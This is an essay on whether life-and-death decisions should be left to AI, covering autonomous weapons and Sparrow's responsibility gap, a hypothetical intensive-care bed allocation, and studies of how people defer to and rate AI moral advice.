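The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument against autonomous weapons in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. A court could convict a human pilot of a war crime for doing this. Sparrow asks who should take the blame when there is no pilot.

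Sparrow argues that people may wage war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so it is wrong to use weapons such as an aircraft that chooses its own targets. The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could make mistakes, and they can't predict every choice of a system that learns from experience. The commander ordered the mission but not the particular attack, and the more freely the aircraft chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to control but understands too little to bear full responsibility.

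The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible. The experts' draft of December 2025 likewise declared that states and individuals can't transfer responsibility to machines. This reply works well if the commander knew the risk. For example, if tests show that a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1 of 500 attacks, a commander who launches it on a crowded road has accepted that risk and can be held responsible for the choice, like an officer who orders inaccurate artillery to fire near a village.

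The reply is also convincing for a weapon like the Harpy, which does what its designers built it to do. But Sparrow was writing about future systems whose behaviour nobody could fully predict, a description that fits today's large AI models much better than the weapons of 2007. If a weapon controlled by such a model attacks surrendering soldiers after passing every test, the commander may have been as careful as anyone could be. A government can decide in advance who must explain the attack and compensate the families, but this doesn't make the commander guilty. Convicting the commander anyway would be unjust in the same way as blaming a test driver for choices made by the car's designers.

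Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) concludes that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. An opponent can answer that nobody deserves blame for many deaths in war, such as those caused when a missile's engine fails and it falls on a house. Sparrow's example still seems different, because the weapon selected the surrendering soldiers as its target, while the missile hit the house by chance.

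### What a machine can't weigh

Another objection is that the decision to kill should be made only by someone who understands what a life is worth and can decide against killing. This would apply even if someone could take the blame for the decision. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to data and the operations of a machine.

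George Orwell described such a decision from the Spanish Civil War. He had a half-dressed enemy soldier in his sights, running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, because a man in that state seemed too much like himself. The law of war allowed him to shoot, so applying it perfectly would not have stopped a machine from firing.

Designers could give a machine a rule to spare half-dressed soldiers, but only if they had already seen why it mattered. There is no complete list of such situations. On this view, the machine would also be following the rule without recognising the soldier as a fellow human being.

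Opponents reply that most killing in modern war involves no such moment. A gunner who fires a shell at a position 20 kilometres away never sees the people there, and a landmine explodes no matter who steps on it. If the objection were that a killer must look at each victim, it would apply to these weapons too. Supporters of the objection can answer that a person at least chose to fire at that position at that time. They can also accept the comparison with landmines, which more than 160 countries have banned.

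This objection gives no reason to ban the ship's gun, which destroys missiles. The objection supports something like the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch wanted that ban in the UN text as well, but was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

### If the machine were more accurate than a soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could one day obey the law of war better than people do, because they don't feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. They can also wait for more certainty before firing, because losing a machine is better than losing a soldier. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. Russia said in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

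Whether autonomous weapons can identify lawful targets is a technical question, and the answer will differ by task. Recognising a radar signal is far easier than telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or noticing that someone wants to surrender. Enemies will also try to fool the machine, so a weapon that performs well on a test range may not do so for long in a war. And if a thousand drones run the same software, one flaw can cause them all to make the same mistake before anyone corrects it, whereas soldiers make different mistakes.

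If engineers solved all these problems, and machines wrongly killed civilians in 5 of every 1,000 attacks while soldiers did so in 20, Amodei's objection would no longer apply, and neither would any other argument based on unreliability. The case for having a person approve each target would also be much weaker, because reviewers might reject more correct decisions than wrong ones.

Sparrow's argument would still apply, since perhaps nobody would deserve blame for the 5 remaining attacks. But relying on it would mean accepting 15 more wrongful attacks so that a person could be blamed for them. That is hard to defend to the victims' families, particularly as armies leave many of their own soldiers' mistakes unpunished. The responsibility gap seems a better reason to demand predictable weapons and named commanders than to reject a much safer machine.

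The objection about the value of life would keep more of its force, because it applies even to the 995 attacks in which the machine followed the law. People who hold it think that a human should decide whether to kill even a lawful target, and no test can show that they are wrong. They would still have to say how many civilian deaths they would accept to keep that decision human.

Another argument against autonomous weapons is that governments may use force more often if they no longer risk their own soldiers. Suppose soldiers would carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 2% of them, or 20 attacks. Machines that wrongly killed civilians in only 1% of attacks, but carried out 3,000, would do so in 30. It is uncertain whether autonomy would increase the use of force this much, but neither greater accuracy nor human approval of individual targets prevents such an increase, which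 only the people who decide whether to fight and how many weapons to send can do.

Speed remains a good argument for autonomy for the ship, however accurate people are, because a sailor can't approve ten interceptions in 30 seconds. The argument is much weaker for the loitering munition, because its commander chose when to attack and usually has time to look at the area first, unless the target is about to move or the enemy has jammed the link.

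## Ethical judgements: should they be reserved for people?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would want a human to decide whether to kill even if machines made fewer mistakes. Similar demands exist outside war. On 23 November 2021, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. According to the text reproduced by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". UNESCO also asks governments to ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal liability for AI systems to humans. The recommendation isn't binding, and it's unclear whether doctors have "ceded" a decision if they write a rule and software applies it.

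Accuracy can't justify requiring human review if the reviewer doesn't improve it. Supporters have four other arguments. Some support having a person review every case, while others support only human control over the values the machine applies.

### One bed and two patients

Suppose an intensive-care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. Software trained on earlier patients estimates their chances of survival.

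| | Survives with the bed | Survives without it | Gain from the bed | Further years of life if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 34 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 50 |
| Bernard, 71 | 55% | 15% | 40 points | 12 |

If the hospital gives beds to the patients most likely to survive in them, Anna gets the bed. If it wants to save as many lives as possible, Bernard gets it. With Anna in the bed, the expected number of survivors is 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95, and with Bernard in it, 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. Over 100 such pairs, the difference is 20 lives. If the hospital counts years of life, Anna gets the bed again, because the bed gives her an expected 0.2 × 50 = 10 extra years and Bernard only 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. A hospital that thinks both have an equal claim might toss a coin.

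The survival figures are a technical matter, and software may well predict them better than doctors do. The hospital can check whether about 80% of patients like Anna survive with a bed, though nobody can observe how the same patients would have fared without one. How much survival should count is an ethical question. The hospital cannot determine from any amount of patient data whether 20 lives matter more than the years that the younger patients lose.

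Choosing what the software predicts can also involve an ethical judgement, which the person choosing may not notice. For example, if the software predicts survival for five years instead of survival until discharge, people with chronic illnesses will get lower scores.

### Someone who answers for the decision

When something goes morally wrong, people want to ask questions, hear explanations and hold someone responsible, according to research cited in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026). Suppose Anna gets the bed, Bernard dies, and his daughter asks why. A language model could write her a clear and sympathetic explanation, but it can't resign or pay compensation, and it has nothing to lose if the explanation is bad. A person who expects to face the daughter has a reason to make the decision carefully.

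The daughter may want to know why the hospital put her father's chances at 55%, or why it preferred a younger patient. The doctor on duty can discuss the 55%, but only the people who adopted the rule for choosing between patients can properly defend it. Answerability therefore supports requiring named people to take responsibility for the rule and someone to explain each decision to the family. It doesn't require a doctor to approve every allocation in advance, and requiring a signature could help the hospital's board shift the blame to the doctor.

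The responsibility gap that Sparrow saw in autonomous weapons is smaller when a hospital uses a fixed formula, because the formula applies criteria that the hospital's board chose. The gap would grow if the hospital let a language model choose the criteria for each patient.

### Justice in the particular case

Another argument is that justice requires someone to judge each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier ones. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this "individual justice". An earlier paper by Binns, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that we can't "pronounce rightly in general terms" about some things, including human behaviour. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. The paper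 suggests that a person can look at information the algorithm doesn't use and reason about mitigating circumstances in ways the algorithm can't.

If a doctor discovers that Bernard's 15% is based on another patient's blood test, correcting it is a technical matter. But suppose the figures are right, and Bernard is so ill only because the same hospital wrongly sent him home two days earlier. Many people would think the hospital owes him something, even if the rule favours Anna. The people who wrote the rule probably didn't think of such a case.

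The argument works best against scores that place a patient in a group of similar patients. A current language model can read Bernard's whole file and comment on the mistaken discharge, although nobody listed it as a factor. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that many uses of AI need this kind of reasoning, because fixed moral rules can't anticipate every consideration. It also cites evidence that models are better at discussing moral concepts than at applying them consistently. A study reported by PsyPost found that small changes in wording affected models' moral decisions far more than people's. Newer models may well do better, which would weaken the objection that they are unreliable, but not the objection that Bernard deserves the attention of another human being.

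Human decision-makers don't always give that attention either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge who effectively looks at only three or four facts gives the defendant little more individual consideration than a formula would. But this doesn't refute Binns, because a decision tree could predict nearly all of a judge's decisions and still miss the few that matter for individual justice, where the judge noticed something unusual.

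Of the four arguments, this one most supports having a person in every case, because nobody knows in advance which cases are exceptional. But the 2019 paper describes the need for individual consideration as occasional, so it may be enough to have someone available to hear claims that a case is different. Binns recognises that individual judgement can conflict with consistency and may be given to some people more than others. If the hospital reviews only cases where a family objects, patients with a doctor in the family will probably do best.

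### Who may settle contested values

An early program called MedEthEx shows why expertise doesn't settle such questions. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly) and then marked the right response. The program worked out a rule that reproduced that one ethicist's answers. But *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and that medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and even whole ethical frameworks.

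Two ethicists could agree on every figure for Anna and Bernard and still choose different patients. According to the democratic argument, the people who live under the rule should settle such disagreements, through institutions they can influence and whose leaders they can replace. Finding the best rule wouldn't give a machine the authority to impose it on everyone, any more than it would give a philosopher that authority.

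This argument requires people to set the values beforehand, but it gives no special role to the doctor at the bedside. It counts against a doctor who replaces the public rule with a private one, and against a software company that builds its own undisclosed weights for age and survival into its product.

A parliament will rarely vote on such weights, so a health ministry or hospital board will probably choose them. Majorities can also be unfair to minorities. If most voters are healthy, they may accept a rule that puts disabled people last, so courts need the power to strike it down.

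### Taking a machine's word for it

Most of us believe a physicist who says there are more than four phases of matter, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, priest or ethics professor says so. Philosophers call this moral deference. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, summarise the objections to it. Hills and Howell argue that it limits a person's moral growth. Crisp considers it unvirtuous, and Fileva thinks it reduces what people contribute to their moral community. Someone who only defers may have the right answer without understanding why, and so may not notice when it stops being right.

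Deferring to AI on factual questions is often sensible. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) observes that AI increasingly outperforms human experts, and proposes that people decide how far to rely on it by looking at their total evidence. A doctor can reasonably accept the 55% without being able to recalculate it. But if the board counts years of life only because an AI model recommended it, the board can give Bernard's daughter no other reason for doing so.

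Some ethicists care mainly about outcomes and would prefer to defer to a machine that is morally better than we are. They have a point, because it would be strange to require doctors to work out each allocation themselves for the sake of their own moral growth when a wrong decision harms the patient. Their argument is weaker for the people who set the rule, who have to explain and revise it. It also assumes that we can recognise a morally better machine. *Limitations of Computational Morality* explains that developers can test a cancer-detection system and reduce its risks, but that it is much less clear how to test a chatbot that gives moral advice.

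Even when a human reviewer is required, the reviewer may defer to the machine by adopting its values. Landes and colleagues studied this in three experiments with people in Britain. In the first, 189 participants read four sentences of AI-written advice on each of six dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would sell for $300 online. The advice was either to act selfishly or to act generously. It influenced participants' answers equally whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a philosopher, although participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

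In the second experiment, 490 participants first asked an AI assistant for help with other problems. The researchers had instructed the assistant to give half of them useless advice. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Its later advice about the dilemma still changed people's answers about as much as advice from the assistant that had given good advice.

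The third experiment, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for selling to the highest bidder. A recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma moved answers by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and one with good reasons was no more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved answers about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept moral advice if it seems good enough, without really being convinced by the reasons.

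These were small shifts in answers about invented situations, and a doctor deciding about a bed would presumably think harder. But *A moral Turing test* also found an influence that people didn't notice. Participants agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, yet in complex scenarios they tended to prefer the AI's judgements. Showing reviewers conflicting advice might help. In a dissertation, Wolff found that participants mostly followed the advice when a human and an AI adviser agreed, but when the two disagreed, they decided based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. A hospital could show its board the best argument for Anna and the best one for Bernard.

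### What people want from machines

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked people in the United States and Canada about decisions in driving, parole, medicine and war. In one story, a boy had been hit by a car. An operation could save him from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Even when participants read that the operation had succeeded, they found it less acceptable for a computer to have made the decision than for a doctor (2.71 against 3.43 on a five-point scale).

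The researchers then asked 100 people who should decide. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. Many supervision laws require roughly this last arrangement. In another study, participants had to choose between the doctor and the computer. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose the computer, but 72% did when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

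Most people gave up their preference for a human when they could see that it would mean 20 fewer successful decisions in every 100. But when each participant judged only one decision-maker, raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference. If a survey about human oversight doesn't mention such a difference in success rates, people may say that a person should make life-and-death decisions but change their minds once they learn that fewer of those decisions would succeed.

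People have a higher opinion of AI when they read what it writes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes research that Danica Dillion and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. Nine hundred Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They weren't told that some of the advice came from an AI, and they found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

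In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used 20 dilemmas from the same column and told GPT-4 to imitate Appiah's style. They included a panel of clergy and academics who work on ethics. The panel preferred the AI's advice in 55.5% of comparisons without knowing the source, though with so few experts this could be chance.

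They then ran a larger experiment with 642 members of the public. Asked in advance whose advice they would want, participants chose the AI for 27% of the dilemmas. Those who read both answers preferred the AI's 47% of the time when the sources were labelled and 54% of the time when they were not. The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the later groups were asked which advice was more useful, a slightly different question. The 7-point gap between the labelled and unlabelled answers is easier to interpret, and shows that some people marked the advice down only because a machine had written it.

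### Why high ratings don't show that the advice is right

An AI's writing style may raise the ratings its moral judgements receive. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral judgements by GPT-4 more highly than those by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the way the AI writes. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its higher ratings. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the quality of the advice from how smoothly the AI expressed it.

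Appiah's own explanation, according to Knowledge at Wharton, is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". Its advice would then sound sensible to most readers even when most readers are wrong. Readers in 1850, for example, might have given high marks to a columnist who told wives to hand over their wages to their husbands. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He sees no reason to trust the average rater more than Appiah, because someone who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about for a long time.

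A laboratory can check an AI model's diagnosis of skin cancer by examining the tissue, but if the model recommends giving the bed to Anna, researchers can only collect more opinions. The ratings are still some evidence of quality, because a panel of clergy and ethicists would probably have noticed cruel or confused advice. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may give better advice, but higher scores would still be based on opinions. People who write to a columnist can also ignore the answer, whereas Bernard can't ignore the allocation of the bed.

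### The case against a human reviewer

Opponents of reserving ethical judgements for people can point out that human moral judgement is unreliable too. A bare recommendation changed what Landes's participants thought about a promise to an uncle. Other examples are the bail judges who overreacted to a single violent case and the German professionals who were biased against Italian applicants.

Suppose ten doctors take turns on the night shift. Six want to save the most lives and would choose Bernard, while four want to save the most years of life and would choose Anna. Bernard then has a 60% chance of getting the bed, depending on which night he falls ill, so the hospital is running a lottery that nobody decided to hold. All ten doctors may be thoughtful, but none has more authority than the others to choose the values, and a law requiring one of them to approve the allocation doesn't change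 this.

A rule that the authorities publish in advance may show patients more respect. People can debate it before they know whether they will be in Anna's position or Bernard's, which makes it easier for them to be impartial, and they can object while it can still be changed. Once the rule applies, it doesn't matter whether a patient is charming or speaks the doctor's language. Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision would protect the accuracy of the 55%, and a published rule would add a fair way of using that figure.

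I would expect most supporters of human judgement to accept much of this for ordinary cases.

 

The argument holds only if the public could really influence the rule and the software applies it as published. Applying a vendor's secret weights would also be consistent, but it would not show patients respect. Even a rule that everyone accepted could be unfair to Bernard if his own hospital had sent him home by mistake.

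### Where a supervision rule would put the person

A law might require only that a doctor approve every allocation. At three in the morning, the doctor sees the name "Anna" on a screen. This check is useful because the doctor may notice that a blood test belongs to someone else. But like the loan officer who sees only "refuse", the doctor sees neither the survival figures nor the rule, and the law makes no one in particular responsible for the rule.

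A better law would require a public body to adopt and publish the rule before the software applies it. The screen would show the survival figures separately from the rule. A doctor who changed a figure would have to give a medical reason. A doctor who thought the rule wronged a particular patient would call a colleague who was treating neither patient, and both doctors would have to agree to an exception and write down why. The public body would read these reasons regularly. If mistaken discharges kept coming up, it could decide how much they should count. Hospitals, unlike the crew of a ship under missile attack, usually have at least a few minutes to consider an exception.

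This arrangement would fit UNESCO's recommendation on any reading, because people would choose the rule and keep the final say over each bed. It is less clear whether a hospital could let the software assign beds by itself under a published rule. That would be compatible with answerability if someone explained the decisions, and with democratic authority if the public body could change the rule. Individual justice is the main reason to insist that a doctor decide.

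The strength of that reason depends on how doctors use the power to make exceptions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 allocations involve something like Bernard's mistaken discharge. Doctors recognise 6 of them, but they also make 15 exceptions because they prefer younger patients or like someone's family. Six patients get what the hospital owes them, and 15 lose a bed that the public rule had given them. Requiring a colleague's agreement might prevent most of the 15 unjustified exceptions, and perhaps one or two of the 6 justified ones. A hospital could run a trial to count the exceptions, but someone would still have to judge which were justified, and people with different values would arrive at different totals.
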